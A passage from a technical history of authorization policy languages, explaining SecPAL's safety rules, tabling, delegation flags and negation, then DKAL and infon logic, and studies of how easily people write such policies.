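Assertion 6 compares two unknown values, a file and a directory, which RTC does not allow. Another example from Becker and colleagues lets STS issue access tickets for at most eight hours:

```
FileServer says STS can say∞ x has access from start till end
    if end - start <= 8 hours
```

This also compares two values that are unknown when the policy author writes the rule. But a ticket arrives with both times filled in, so the engine just has to subtract one from the other. Becker and colleagues observed that authorization policies generally use constraints this way. They therefore put almost no limits on the constraints themselves, and instead require assertions to guarantee that every variable has a value before the engine checks a constraint.

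Under the 2007 definition, an assertion is safe if it meets three requirements. Its conditions must not contain `can say`. Every variable in the constraint must also occur elsewhere in the assertion. And if the conclusion does not contain `can say`, every variable in the conclusion must also occur in a condition other than the constraint.

| Assertion | Safe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FileServer says x can read handbook | no | nothing supplies x |
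| FileServer says x can read handbook if x is a user | yes | the condition supplies x |
| FileServer says Bob can read handbook if Bob is a user, t <= currentTime() | no | nothing supplies t |
| FileServer says STS can say0 x is a user | yes | the statement by STS will supply x |

SecPAL requires only that the engine can check a constraint in polynomial time once its variables have values. Dates, paths, text patterns and a programmer's own functions all qualify. They can be mixed without trouble, because checking a date and then a path takes only the sum of the two times. Mixing was dangerous in constraint Datalog because the engine had to reason about values it did not know yet. The program that counted forever contained the rule `n(Y) :- n(X), Y = -X`. A SecPAL version would be unsafe, because `Y` appears in the conclusion but otherwise only in the constraint.

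The drawback is that SecPAL cannot derive a fact that covers a whole range, which Li and Mitchell's engine could do for Stanford's machines and dates. In SecPAL, even "Alice can read x if x matches /docs/*" is unsafe. A policy author has to write "Alice can read /docs" and have the server check whether the requester can read some directory that contains the file. This is enough to decide requests, but the engine cannot work out in general which future tickets a chain of delegations would allow.

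The 2006 definition restricted who may speak by requiring the principal before `can say` to be a constant or to occur in a condition. The 2007 version dropped this requirement, so a server can let people register themselves by writing `FileServer says x can say0 x is a user`. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) cites this form when discussing the claims that AI agents rely on when they select something. It points out that SecPAL assumes a statement with a definite speaker and subject, whereas a package description is marketing prose.

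### Translation to Datalog

To evaluate assertions, an engine first turns them into Datalog with constraints. Each "says" gets an extra argument for the delegation flag, written here in square brackets. Assertion 6 becomes two rules:

```
FileServer says[k] x can say∞ y can read doc :-
    FileServer says[k] x can read dir,
    doc within dir, markedConfidential(doc) ≠ Yes.

FileServer says[∞] y can read doc :-
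    x says[∞] y can read doc,
    FileServer says[∞] x can say∞ y can read doc.
```

Each head or condition is an ordinary predicate with a long name. For example, "A says x can say∞ y can read doc" is one predicate applied to the speaker, the flag, `x`, `y` and `doc`. The upper rule restates the assertion, and the variable `k` gives its conditions the same flag as its conclusion. The lower rule is the deduction rule (can say), specialised to this permission. For every rule it produces, the translation also adds one for aliases. An assertion with several nested uses of `can say` produces one delegation rule per level. Becker and colleagues prove that the Datalog program has exactly the consequences that the three deduction rules allow.

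The upper rule breaks Datalog's ordinary safety condition because `y` occurs only in its head. An engine listing all the rule's consequences would have to name everybody in the world as a possible reader. Becker and colleagues avoid this by dividing each predicate's arguments into inputs, which must have values when the engine queries the predicate, and outputs, which the answer supplies. In the lower rule, the engine first gets `x`, `y` and `doc` from a statement someone has actually made, then checks whether the file server had delegated that much authority. The order of conditions therefore matters, unlike in plain Datalog, but the translation sets that order.

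### Why Prolog can loop and tabling cannot

Working in rounds, as in the staff example, would be wasteful for SecPAL because each request brings its own tokens. The engine would have to recompute every consequence for each request, including many irrelevant to it. Working backwards from the question, as Prolog does, is better, but Prolog's method can fail on a single delegation rule.

Suppose Prolog must decide whether the file server says that the cluster can read /project/data. The lower rule above matches, and its first condition is that some speaker says so. The file server is one possible speaker, so Prolog applies the same rule to the same question again. If Prolog tries Alice's assertion first, it may find the proof before it falls into this loop. But if Alice has signed nothing, Prolog can refuse only after exhausting every possibility, which it never does. Exploring all branches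 in parallel doesn't help either, because the search tree is infinite.

The remedy is *tabling*, which means storing every question the engine has asked and every answer it has found. In the example, the engine proceeds as follows:

1. It records the question "Does FileServer say that Cluster can read /project/data?" and applies the delegation rule.
2. It records the more general question "Who says that Cluster can read /project/data?" and looks for matching rules.
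3. Alice's assertion gives the answer "Alice", which the engine stores. The delegation rule matches too, but leads to the question from step 2. Because this is already in the table, the engine puts that branch on a waiting list instead of starting again.
4. It passes the answer "Alice" to every branch waiting for it. They continue with the remaining condition, whether the file server lets Alice delegate this permission, and assertions 2 and 6 answer yes.

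If Alice had signed nothing, step 3 would produce no answers. The branches waiting for those answers would never resume, and the engine would stop and deny the request.

This always terminates, for much the same reason as evaluation in rounds. Assertions create no new constants, so there are finitely many different questions, apart from the names of their variables, and finitely many answers to each. The engine starts a search for each question at most once and stores each answer at most once. Becker and colleagues bound the number of steps by

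$$4\,C^{M+V}N,$$

where $N$ is the number of rules, $C$ the number of relevant constants, and $M$ and $V$ the largest numbers of variables in a rule's head and body. If individual rules stay small, the bound is polynomial in the size of the policy. The table also records which rule and which earlier answers produced each new one, so the engine can print a proof of any permission it grants.

Humphrey, Park and colleagues (2007), in *Fine-Grained Access Control for GridFTP using SecPAL*, tested Microsoft's engine on a file-transfer server at the University of Virginia. Authorization took about 50 milliseconds on average, of which the engine used less than 12. Most of the rest was spent collecting attributes, tokens and policies. Setting up the encrypted connection took roughly 650 milliseconds more. The test used only two simple policies, so it does not show how the engine performs with long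 chains of delegation. The server also gave refused users no reason, because their existing programs didn't expect one and the engine has no proof to return when it fails to find one.

### "Not" only in queries

SecPAL assertions cannot contain a negated fact, so SecPAL is monotonic, meaning that adding an assertion never removes a conclusion. A policy can still depend on a fact being absent, but only through the *query* that the server sends to the engine when a request arrives. A query can combine facts and constraints with "and", "or", "not" and "there exists". The policy author lists one query for each kind of operation in an *authorization query table*.

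The engine first evaluates the individual facts using the assertions, which can be recursive but contain no negation, and then combines the answers. No assertion can depend on a "not", which rules out the auditor paradox, in which two people each qualify only if the other does not. Policy authors also don't have to arrange predicates in layers. Becker and colleagues also thought that negation in one visible place would be easier to understand than negation scattered over many rules.

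Queries have their own safety condition. The engine evaluates them from left to right, and every variable inside a "not" must already have a value unless "there exists" introduces it there. For example, a query for one-sided sharing, where x lets y read a file but y has not let x read it, is safe because the first part gives x, y and the file their values. Replacing x with a new variable z in the second part would make the query unsafe, because z would have no value.

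For payments that need two bank managers, the 2007 paper uses a table like this one, where `m` is the person asking and `p` the payment:

```
may-initiate(m, p):
    Bank says m is a manager,
    not exists x (Bank says x has initiated p)

may-authorize(m, p):
    Bank says m is a manager,
    Bank says x has initiated p,
    x ≠ m
```

When Alice initiates payment 47, the server adds the assertion "Bank says Alice has initiated payment 47". If she then tries to authorize it, the query fails because the only possible value of `x` is Alice. Bob can authorize it. The "not" in the first query prevents Alice and Bob from both initiating the same payment, which would let Alice authorize it because Bob had initiated it too.

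The 2006 version put the "not" in the second query instead. A manager could authorize a payment as long as the bank did not say that she had initiated it. That would let her authorize a payment that nobody had initiated, or one she had initiated herself if the bank lost the record. In the 2007 version, a lost record blocks authorization until someone initiates the payment again. The table doesn't include a step for adding the record to the server, so programmers have to handle that separately unless they use something like Becker and Nanz's logic for policies that change.

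The same mechanism can make a denial override a permission:

```
may-access(x):
    FileServer says x has access from start till end,
    start <= currentTime() <= end,
    not exists start2, end2 (
        FileServer says x has no access from start2 till end2,
        start2 <= currentTime() <= end2)
```

SecPAL's engine treats "has no access" as an ordinary predicate, so it can derive both that Bob has access and that he has no access. Only the query gives the prohibition priority, and a different query could rank several levels of permission and prohibition. Becker and colleagues recommend using prohibitions sparingly, if at all, because they make policies harder to understand.

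SecPAL's alias rule (can act as) applies every fact about one principal, including prohibitions, to any principal that can act as it. If a hospital bars foundation trainees from a set of files, and senior practitioners can act as foundation trainees, the access query also denies senior practitioners access.

### What the separation gives up

Assertions can't use a condition that exists only in a query. Suppose a university wants to certify that a student is in good standing if she is enrolled and not suspended. In a language with stratified negation, the university could write this as one ordinary rule, and other rules could build on its conclusion. In SecPAL, the university can't issue it as an assertion, so each shop that relies on the university would have to put the test for suspensions into its own query table.

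Delegation causes a more serious problem. Suppose the file server prohibits Alice from reading /project/data without withdrawing assertion 2, and uses a query in which a prohibition on reading overrides a permission. When Alice asks for the file, the server refuses. But assertion 6 tests only whether Alice *can* read the directory, and the engine still derives that she can. She can therefore delegate access to the file to the cluster, which is not prohibited from reading it, and have the cluster read it for her. The server's administrator cannot add "and x is not prohibited" to assertion 6, because SecPAL does not allow negated facts in assertions.

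Withdrawing assertion 2 would stop both Alice and the cluster, and SecPAL has a separate mechanism for withdrawing assertions. Each assertion has an identifier, and its issuer can sign a statement that revokes it, optionally from a given date, or delegate the right to revoke it. The engine removes all revoked assertions before it evaluates a query. Nobody can revoke a revocation, because that could lead to the same circular cases as unrestricted negation. If a revocation is lost, the old assertion stays in force, so removing revoked assertions this way is no safer than using "not" when information is missing.

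SecPAL bans negated facts, but its assertions can still contain hidden assumptions. Assertion 6 lets people share a file if `markedConfidential(doc) ≠ Yes`. SecPAL permits this condition because it is a constraint, which the file server evaluates using its own records. If someone forgets to mark a confidential file, the rule treats it as shareable. The language is monotonic in its assertions but not in the data that its functions read.

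The separation caused Humphrey and colleagues practical difficulties when they tried to keep students from accessing certain files. Their policy admitted anyone with a university email address, and the query also required that the university directory not list the user as a student. The server looked up the role itself, so a student could not get in by withholding it. This worked, but they had to write the query into the file server specially, and they worried that such policies would not combine well with others. The directory used only eight roles, so listing the permitted ones was hardly more work, and they eventually rewrote the policy that way.

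Larger policies would need a more expressive query language. Cassandra's health policy, for example, requires counting agents and denials. Becker and colleagues say SecPAL could express the whole policy if queries also had an operator for such calculations, which they expected to be easy to add.

### How far authority may travel

SecPAL has the same two basic settings for re-delegation as SPKI, none and unlimited, written 0 and ∞. An author can still set any numeric limit, as in Delegation Logic, by nesting `can say`. Suppose Alice wants Bob to decide who counts as her friend, and to be able to hand this decision to others, but no further:

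```
Alice says Bob can say0 q is a friend
Alice says Bob can say0 p can say0 q is a friend
```

The upper assertion covers Bob's own choices. Under the lower one, Bob can sign "Charlie can say0 q is a friend", and Alice then accepts Charlie's choices too. (In Becker and colleagues' version Bob signs the ∞ form, but none of the three rules turns ∞ into 0, so he needs the 0 form.) If Charlie tries to appoint Doris, Alice ignores the attempt. Each further step Alice wants to allow takes another assertion with one more `can say0`. The same method handles Li and colleagues' example of an employee who needs a temporary key for a laptop, since her company can allow exactly one extra step.

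Alice might care less about the length of the chain than about who is in it. She can use a predicate, "is a delegator", to admit only people with an email address at one company:

```
Alice says Bob is a delegator
Alice says p can say0 q is a friend if p is a delegator
Alice says p can say0 q is a delegator
    if p is a delegator, q possesses Email e,
       e matches *@fabrikam.com
```

Bob can make Charlie a delegator if Charlie has a Fabrikam address, Charlie can do the same for Dana, and so on without limit. Each of them can name friends, who can have any address. Becker and colleagues call this *width-bounded* delegation. The flag is 0 in each step, so a delegator can pass on the role only through Alice's last assertion, which checks the address. This guarantee holds only if Alice has no other assertions about friends or delegators. It also depends on whoever certifies email addresses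 for her, since a false address would let an outsider become a delegator.

Alice's assertions here limit who can take part in deciding, whereas Li and colleagues' method with a throwaway key limited who could end up with access.

### Renaming a predicate

A depth limit is of little use if the person it restricts can get around it by changing a word. Suppose Alice trusts Charlie to name her friends but doesn't want him to delegate the choice. He signs two assertions of his own:

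```
Charlie says x is a friend if x is a friend2
Charlie says Doris can say0 x is a friend2
```

Alice's limit covers "is a friend" but not "is a friend2", a predicate Charlie invented. Doris signs "Eve is a friend2". Charlie's delegation makes this his own statement, and his other assertion turns it into "Eve is a friend". Becker and colleagues found that this trick defeats the depth limits of both XrML and Delegation Logic. Delegation Logic treats a conclusion Charlie reaches through one of his own rules as his direct statement, with length 1, no matter how many other people contributed to its conditions.

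In SecPAL the trick fails because the flag applies to the whole derivation. Alice's delegation has the flag 0, so the rule (can say) requires a proof of "Charlie says Eve is a friend" with the flag 0. Under the rule (cond), deriving this from Charlie's renaming assertion requires a proof of "Charlie says Eve is a friend2" with the same flag. That fact comes from Doris, and only (can say) can turn her statement into Charlie's. But (can say) produces only conclusions with the flag ∞, so the proof fails. Becker and colleagues show that any derivation with the flag 0 uses assertions from a single issuer. They prefer two flags to arbitrary numbers because this guarantee would be much harder to achieve if the engine had to count.

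The strict rule also blocks some arrangements that look reasonable. If the shop in Li and colleagues' credit example gives its bank a SecPAL delegation with the flag 0, the shop will reject ratings that the engine derives from the card companies' statements. The shop would have to use ∞ and lose control over further delegation, or the bank would have to work out each rating itself and sign the result. Delegation Logic doesn't restrict what the bank bases its ratings on. The right rule depends on whether the shop wants to limit who may give a rating or whose information may influence one.

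No policy language can stop Charlie from asking Doris for a name and signing the statement himself. In 2005, a contributor to an OASIS mailing list about XACML, an XML-based standard for access policies, made the same point about bans on delegation in general, noting that someone who holds a right can always exercise it on another person's behalf. He still thought such bans were worth writing down because they tell people what the policy is. SecPAL's limit does somewhat more than state the policy, since Charlie has to sign a separate statement for every friend Doris suggests.

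## 2008–2012: DKAL and who knows what

SecPAL records who made each statement but not whom it was for. Its engine pools all the assertions it holds, and any of them can contribute to any answer. When SecPAL appeared in 2006, Itay Neeman, a mathematician at UCLA, was visiting Yuri Gurevich at Microsoft Research. They saw that requesters could use the pool to learn things nobody had told them, and that principals could not quote to others what they had heard. Their own language, DKAL (Distributed-Knowledge Authorization Language), gives statements an addressee and allows nested quotations.

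### Learning a secret from a parking permit

*DKAL* (Gurevich and Neeman, 2008) illustrates the first gap with Bob, a receptionist at an intelligence agency who wants to know which of his colleagues are secret agents. He doesn't dare ask, but he controls a visitor parking space. He issues a rule that any secret agent may park there, and adds that he accepts the agency's word on who is one. When he then asks who may park there, the engine returns a list of agents.

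The engine has applied SecPAL's rules correctly, but it tests Bob's condition against facts Bob may not see. *Distributed-Knowledge Authorization Language* (Gurevich and Neeman, 2008), the long version of the paper, finds a similar risk in Binder, Delegation Logic and RT.

Each of the obvious fixes has a drawback. Cassandra doesn't accept conditional credentials from outsiders, which Gurevich and Neeman considered too restrictive. An engine could keep confidential facts in a separate compartment, but some permissions depend on both confidential and other facts. Labeling each fact with its intended audience doesn't help if Bob can write his rule about the labeled fact.

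### Knowing and saying

In DKAL each principal computes its own knowledge, from its own policy and from the messages other principals send it. A policy contains two kinds of assertion. One adds to the principal's knowledge and the other sends a message to somebody. Both can have conditions, but an engine tests those conditions only against what the author of the assertion knows. Two built-in rules, slightly simplified here, connect messages to knowledge:

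```
q knows (p said x) :- p says x to q.
a knows x :- a knows (p said x), a knows (p trusted on x).
```

Here `x` stands for an *infon*, DKAL's word for a piece of information. As in Binder, q accepts what p said only if it trusts p on that matter.

Bob's trick now fails because the agency addresses its list to the departments that need it. Bob never learns what the agency said, and his parking rule can use only what he knows.

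Addressing statements to specific recipients can also limit liability. In another of Gurevich and Neeman's examples, a state agency issues David a document that allows wine shops in that state to sell to him. If he uses it in a neighbouring state with stricter laws, the agency can point out that it never addressed the document to shops there.

### Passing on a quotation

Chux, an online store, gives a discount to employees of a company called Fabricam. It relies on a server, Crypto, to check that certificates are genuine. Fabricam gives Crypto a signed certificate that Chris works there, and Crypto passes this on to Chux as a quotation. Chux's policy has three assertions:

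```
Chux: Crypto trusted on (r said q is an employee of r)
Chux: Fabricam trusted on (q is an employee of Fabricam)
Chux: q can take discount :- q is an employee of Fabricam
```

Chux removes one layer at a time:

| What Chux knows | Why |
|---|---|
| Crypto said Fabricam said Chris is an employee of Fabricam | Crypto's message |
| Fabricam said Chris is an employee of Fabricam | Chux trusts Crypto to report what employers say about their staff |
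| Chris is an employee of Fabricam | Chux trusts Fabricam about its own staff |
| Chris can take the discount | Chux's own rule |

If Chux didn't trust Fabricam, it would stop at the second line, where it knows what Fabricam said but doesn't accept it. If Crypto said that Chris works for Fabricam without quoting Fabricam, Chux would not accept that, because it trusts Crypto only as a reporter. Chux also wouldn't accept a report that Fabricam said Dana works for some other company, because both occurrences of `r` must stand for the same employer. Chux never finds out whether Crypto itself believes that Chris works at Fabricam, because in DKAL a principal can know what others have said to it but not what they know.

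Chux could get the same result without quotation, by trusting Crypto on who works at Fabricam and having Crypto trust Fabricam. But then part of the discount policy would be on Crypto's server, and Chux could not drop Fabricam as a source without someone changing Crypto too. With quotation, Crypto only checks signatures, and Chux makes all the decisions.

DKAL also keeps SecPAL's delegation flags, 0 and ∞. If Chux trusts Crypto with flag 0, Crypto can't base its report on information from another server.

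### Why queries still end

Quotation is a function that builds a new infon from a principal and an old infon, so it can bring back the endless derivations that Binder avoided by stopping at one level. In DKAL, if Alice trusts a publisher on x and has heard of Chux, she can use the delegation rule to derive that the publisher is also trusted on "Chux is trusted on x". Applying the rule again gives "Chux is trusted on 'Chux is trusted on x'", and so on. An engine that derived everything in rounds, as in the staff example, would never finish.

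DKAL's engine works from a query instead, and two restrictions keep the search finite. Variables in a policy can stand for things such as people, files and dates, but never for infons. And a variable can stand only for something the principal has heard of, because DKAL adds the condition "A knows t exists" for every variable t in A's assertions except the addressee. A finite policy mentions finitely many people and files, so these variables have finitely many possible values.

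That leaves the built-in rules, whose variables do range over infons. Gurevich and Neeman prove that an engine needs only finitely many infons to answer any given query, but the proof is hard, and the algorithm and its justification take up more than twenty pages of the long version. The running time is at most polynomial in

$$(|A| + |Q|)^{\delta+1+w},$$

where $|A|$ and $|Q|$ are the lengths of the policy and the query, $\delta$ is the deepest nesting of quotations and $w$ the largest number of variables in an assertion or query. The discount policy nests quotations one deep and has at most two variables per assertion, so the exponent is 4. Each further level of quotation adds one.

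### Conditions for the receiver to check

In the first DKAL, the sender checks every condition before sending a message, which rules out some ordinary arrangements. For example, parents may leave money to their son provided he gets a college degree, but the executors of the will have to check the degree because the parents won't be there. Gurevich and Neeman (2009) say in *DKAL 2* that the need to let someone other than the sender check conditions was the main reason for the redesign.

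They added conditional infons, written x → y and meaning "y, given x". This simplified the language more than they expected. The resulting *infon logic* turned out to extend intuitionistic logic, a well-studied logic in which proving a statement means constructing evidence for it. Trust no longer needed rules of its own, because "p is trusted on saying x" could simply abbreviate

$$(p \text{ said } x) \to x.$$

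The old built-in rules about trust became theorems, and termination followed from general facts about the logic.

Accepting a statement takes more trust in the sender when the message includes a condition for the receiver. If Alice tells Bob that a visitor, Charlie, may read the company letter, Bob learns that Alice *said* so. If she adds "provided that he has signed the non-disclosure agreement" and Bob knows that he has, Bob learns only that Alice *implied* it. To accept that Charlie may read the letter, Bob must then trust what Alice implies, not only what she says outright. Gurevich and Neeman (2011) explain in *Logic of Infons* that without this distinction, such conditions could be used for unwanted delegation or for attacks like the one with the parking space.

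### The inference that primal logic gives up

Full infon logic is expensive: deciding whether one formula follows from others is PSPACE-complete, even without variables. Gurevich and Neeman therefore looked for a fragment that was still good enough for access control. They found one, *primal infon logic*, by weakening a single rule, the one that introduces an implication:

$$\text{full: } \frac{\Gamma, x \vdash y}{\Gamma \vdash x \to y} \qquad\qquad \text{primal: } \frac{\Gamma \vdash y}{\Gamma \vdash x \to y}$$

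Here $\Gamma \vdash y$ means that y follows from the hypotheses $\Gamma$. In the full logic, a principal can assume x, derive y with its help, and conclude x → y. Primal logic lets a principal conclude x → y only if y already follows without x.

Deriving x → y from y can be useful even though y is the stronger statement. A principal who knows y may want to tell somebody else only x → y, or another rule may require the implication as a condition.

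The price is that implications no longer chain. As Cotrini and Gurevich (2013) note, one cannot combine x → y and y → z into x → z. An example from *DKAL 2* shows why this does little harm. Alice wants to play a song and knows two things:

1. If Chux is a licensed seller and said that she may play the song, then the publishers implied that she may.
2. If the publishers implied that she may, then she may.

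In the full logic she can merge these two implications into one that leads from Chux directly to her permission, but in primal logic she can't. She can still apply the first and then the second once a licensing bureau confirms that Chux has a licence and Chux tells her that she may play the song. Similarly, a monitor deciding a request has to check whether the permission follows from the information it has, not what would follow from information it might get later. The lack of the full rule matters more to someone analysing a policy in advance.

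In return, an engine can determine in linear time which of a list of queries follow from a list of hypotheses, as long as quotations stay below some fixed depth. Gurevich and Neeman later dropped "implied" and kept only "said", which made the depth limit unnecessary. For the logic with both operators and no depth limit, *Primal Infon Logic* (Baskar, Naldurg and colleagues, 2013) gives a cubic-time algorithm.

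These results are for *ground* formulas, which contain no variables, but policies usually have variables. As with RT, the number of ground versions of a rule grows quickly with its number of variables. *An Introduction to DKAL* (Blass, de Caso and Gurevich, 2012) puts the worst case for primal logic with variables at exponential time, but found it efficient in practice. It also notes that Datalog is essentially a fragment of this logic that lacks quotation and any rule for introducing implications.

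### SecPAL inside infon logic

The new logic is strong enough to contain SecPAL, apart from its aliases ("can act as"):

| SecPAL | Infon logic |
|---|---|
| `B can say0 f` | (B said f) → f |
| `B can say∞ f` | (B implied f) → f |
| `A says f if g, c` | A said ((g ∧ c) → f) |

SecPAL's engine has access to everybody's statements, so the translation also needs axioms under which every principal repeats whatever any other principal says. Two levels of quotation are then enough. Gurevich and Neeman prove that primal infon logic with these axioms derives everything SecPAL derives.

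The reverse is not true. Suppose Alice says "Bob can say Bob can say x is a friend", and Bob says only "Carol is a friend". SecPAL doesn't make Carol a friend of Alice's, because Bob never signed a statement that he could name her. In primal logic, a statement implies any implication that ends in it, so "Carol is a friend" implies "if Bob said Carol is a friend, then Carol is a friend". By definition, that means Bob is trusted on the matter. The rule also works inside quotations, so Bob counts as having said that he is trusted on it. Alice accepts this, and Carol becomes her friend.

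Bob gains little by this, since in SecPAL he could have got the same result with one more signature. Gurevich and Neeman see the extra conclusions as an advantage, because more justified requests succeed. Still, a SecPAL policy moved to DKAL might grant requests it used to refuse.

### What an answer gives away

Conditional messages brought the leak back, because the receiver tests the sender's condition against its own knowledge. *DKAL 2* warns that if Chux accepts any conditional message from its customers, Bob can make his agreement to the terms of sale depend on a confidential fact about Alice, then learn whether the fact is true by seeing whether Chux sells him the song. DKAL 2 therefore has each principal write *filters*, patterns that describe which messages it will accept and from whom.

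Becker (2012), in *Information Flow in Trust Management Systems*, argued that filters don't solve the problem. When authority passes along a chain of people the service doesn't know, the service can't predict what their messages will look like, so it has to write a broad filter, which lets the attack through. The person who supplied the confidential fact also has to hope that the receiver's filters are strict enough. Becker preferred to change delegation in SecPAL so that the issuer of a credential decides who may "listen to" it. He found the first DKAL safer than the second, but thought its complete ban on such conditions was harsh.

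He also thought that nobody had yet said precisely what a leak was. Even in the parking example, a single "yes" may have another explanation, so an attacker may have to compare the answers to several related requests to be sure.

One candidate was *non-interference*, which requires policies that look the same to an outsider to give that outsider the same answers. Becker considered this too strict, because some answers should depend on confidential facts. For example, a hospital may let a patient read an item in his record only if it contains nothing confidential about somebody else. Gurevich and Neeman's own examples would also fail the test. In one, Chux lets customers with a perfect payment rating download an article before their money arrives, so its answer to Alice depends on her rating, which it never tells her.

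Becker's alternative is *opacity*, under which a fact is safe if the outsider cannot establish it from the answers he can obtain. For example, the patient whose request fails may not learn much if the refusal has several possible reasons. *Information leakage in Datalog-based trust management systems* (Becker and Koleini, 2011) gave the first complete procedure for deciding whether a fact in a Datalog policy is opaque to an attacker who can make a given set of requests. A policy author can therefore check for leaks in advance, but has to specify what the attacker might submit.

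### Messages that carry their own evidence

A principal that receives a quotation still has to decide whether the quoted person really said it. In the discount example, Chux trusts Crypto. *Evidential Authorization* (Blass, Gurevich and colleagues, 2011) describes Evidential DKAL, which reduces the need for such trust by attaching a justification to every message. The justification is either a signature or a logical derivation from signed statements.

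Their main example is a clinical trial. A key manager holds the cryptographic keys to patients' records and should store as little else as possible, so that a bribed technician or a court order can extract little from it. It knows which organisation runs each trial, but not which hospitals take part or which doctors work there. Suppose a doctor wants the record of patient 10. She sends the key manager:

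- a statement signed by the trial's organiser, that anyone her hospital authorizes may read the records of patients in the hospital's range of numbers;
- a statement signed by the hospital, that she may read the records in her own, smaller range;
- a proof that 10 lies in both ranges and that her permission follows.

The key manager verifies the signatures and each step of the proof, then sends her the key. It doesn't have to search for anything or contact the hospital. SD3 divided the work between its evaluator and its checker in the same way, but here the two belong to different parties.

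A derivation can use signed statements and arithmetic, but not the contents of the sender's private database, because the receiver can't check them. Even with a valid proof, the key manager needs an up-to-date list of revoked rights, because the proof doesn't show that the hospital still employs the doctor.

Withdrawing information is awkward in DKAL too. The 2012 version lets a principal "forget" an infon, but as Blass, de Caso and Gurevich show, the infon may survive in another form. Suppose the key manager knows that a doctor may read a record and that she works at the hospital. From the permission alone, primal logic lets the manager derive "if she works at the hospital, she may read the record", and a rule in its policy may cause it to store that implication. If the manager then forgets the permission, it can derive it again from the implication and the fact that she works at the hospital.

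### Specifying the whole exchange

Even a perfect policy engine only answers queries. A separate program, usually written in a general-purpose language, has to send requests, wait for replies and call the engine when needed. In *Constructing Executable Specifications of Authorization Protocols*, Jeannin, de Caso and colleagues (2012) were concerned about errors in this program because a study had found authorization flaws in several online payment services. Their language, DKAL*, covers the messages as well as the policy.

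Their example is an online purchase in five steps:

1. A customer asks a retailer for an item at a certain price.
2. The retailer checks the price, creates an order number and asks for proof of payment.
3. The customer forwards this to a payment provider and authorizes the payment.
4. The provider checks her balance and sends the retailer a signed certificate.
5. The retailer, who trusts the provider about payments, confirms the order.

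Each step is a short rule. This is the last one, with the names shortened:

```
when Retailer said Pay(c, order, item, n)
if   Paid(c, order, n)
then send c (Retailer said Confirm(order, item, n))
```

The `when` clause must match a message, here the retailer's own record of its demand, and the `if` clause must follow from the retailer's knowledge in primal infon logic.

Jeannin and colleagues wrote an interpreter for DKAL* in F*, a programming language whose type checker can verify proofs about programs. They proved that the interpreter takes only actions the rules permit, but not that it takes all of them, so, as with SD3, an error could still make it overlook a valid permission. The work also exposed several bugs in the earlier definition of Evidential DKAL, including a serious one in how it handled variables.

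The proof doesn't show whether the protocol itself is well designed, and the published purchase example seems to have a flaw. The provider's certificate names the customer, the order number and the amount, but not the retailer. A dishonest second retailer could reuse the first retailer's order number, take the customer's payment, and pass the certificate to the first retailer, whose rules would accept it. DKAL began by giving every statement an addressee, but that protects against this attack only if the signed statement includes the addressee.

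The eight test programs are short. The purchase program is 59 lines long and the clinical trial program is 86, not counting configuration files with keys and network ports. Jeannin and colleagues report these lengths but no running times.

### Implementations and users

Gurevich and Neeman reported in 2009 that Microsoft had successfully tried the first version of DKAL, and that the trial led to some of the later changes. For example, they dropped roles based on aliases because they had never used them. Roy D'Souza, a Microsoft architect, then applied DKAL to cloud services shared between organisations, mainly to check compliance with regulations. His projects prompted the evidential version. The engine was available for download and used an ordinary SQL database for much of its reasoning. In 2012, a principal still halted if its rules called for contradictory changes to its knowledge or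 policy.

*Evidential Authorization* ends by saying it was time for such languages to move from academic labs into industry. The clearest sign of outside interest is *Automated Analysis of Scenario-based Specifications of Distributed Access Control Policies* (2012), which reports a successful test of the downloadable engine on a new scenario, with rules for who may write to a shared resource. This test was also a research exercise. Work on the logic has continued for longer than work on the language. *Proof Systems and Models for the First-Order Primal Logic* (2015) extends the logic's theory to formulas with variables, and *Primal logic of information* (2023) continues the work without tying it to access control.

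## 2008–2025: Why few adopted these languages, and what production systems kept

Becker and colleagues conjectured in 2007 that poor usability was a major obstacle to the adoption of policy languages, and they gave SecPAL English-like sentences to address it. The same year, in *The Role of Abduction in Declarative Authorization Policies*, Becker and Nanz conjectured that the lack of tools for analysing policies was also a major obstacle. Ten years later Cao and colleagues still found little practical use, and mainly blamed the work of gathering certificates. Another explanation is that most organisations had one authority in charge of access and didn't need statements from strangers. There is some evidence on each of these explanations, but nobody seems to have measured how much each one mattered.

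### Writing policies in English

The closest thing to a test of the usability conjecture comes from PERMIS, an authorization system for computing grids, which were also SecPAL's first target. PERMIS grants permissions through roles and isn't based on Datalog. In *Expressions of Expertness*, Inglesant, Sasse and colleagues (2008) gave it a *controlled natural language*, a fragment of English with a fixed grammar. Sentences in this language look much like SecPAL's. "Staff can print on HP Laserjet 1" grants a permission, and "I trust David to say who managers are" delegates a decision.

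Inglesant and colleagues first interviewed 45 scientists and others who worked with grids, few of whom knew about role-based access control. Owners of data and machines were settling for all-or-nothing access because they had no easy way to write a policy that fitted their needs. This supports the usability conjecture, since these people did have a reason to share resources across organisations.

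Next, 17 people with good computer skills but no security training each wrote a policy for a small database. Clerks could add and change names, birth dates, addresses and postcodes. Analysts could see only birth dates and postcodes, and owners could read everything but change nothing. Participants took an average of 35 minutes and 45 seconds and 6.6 attempts, each a click on the button that converts the text into a policy. Fifteen finished within 45 minutes and ten attempts. Seven then did a slightly harder task in less than 13 minutes, but it was nearly the same as the first.

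The study gives no error rate, and the number of attempts is a poor substitute because some participants corrected their text before they clicked. Some mistakes were only grammatical, such as leaving out the "from" that the parser required in "Owners can read from Name". Others were conceptual. Several participants declared the whole database to be one resource, which left no way to give analysts just two of its fields. Many confused giving a permission to a role with letting an administrator decide who holds the role, even though the sample text on the screen had two examples of the latter. Nobody wrote unnecessary prohibitions, although users of an earlier graphical editor had done so because they hadn't realised that PERMIS denies whatever the policy doesn't grant.

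Shi and Chadwick (2011), in *A Controlled Natural Language Interface for Authoring Access Control Policies*, measured how accurately people wrote policies. Half of the 20 participants started with the English interface and half with a graphical editor, and each policy was compared with a reference policy, element by element. First-time users of the English interface scored 34% higher on accuracy (the share of what they entered that was correct) and 28% higher on correctness (the share of the reference policy that they got right). Shi and Chadwick report only these differences, so it's unclear how many mistakes either group made. The interface didn't yet support rules with conditions, such as a limit on the number of pages a student may print.

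English sentences therefore seem to help with simple role policies. Neither study tried recursion, conditions or chains of delegation, which are the reasons for using a language like SecPAL at all. And deciding who may assign a role, which is delegation in its simplest form, confused people even in plain English. A reader can find `STS can say0 x is a researcher` perfectly readable and still misjudge what it gives away. (Other researchers tried to spare administrators the writing by translating requirements documents automatically, a job that later went to language models.)

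### What a refused user is missing

SecPAL's engine can print a proof when it grants a request, but it gives a refused user no explanation. Becker and Nanz proposed explaining refusals with *abduction*, which means reasoning backwards from a desired conclusion to the assumptions that would support it. For a refused request, these assumptions are the missing credentials.

One of their examples, with names shortened, has three lines:

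```
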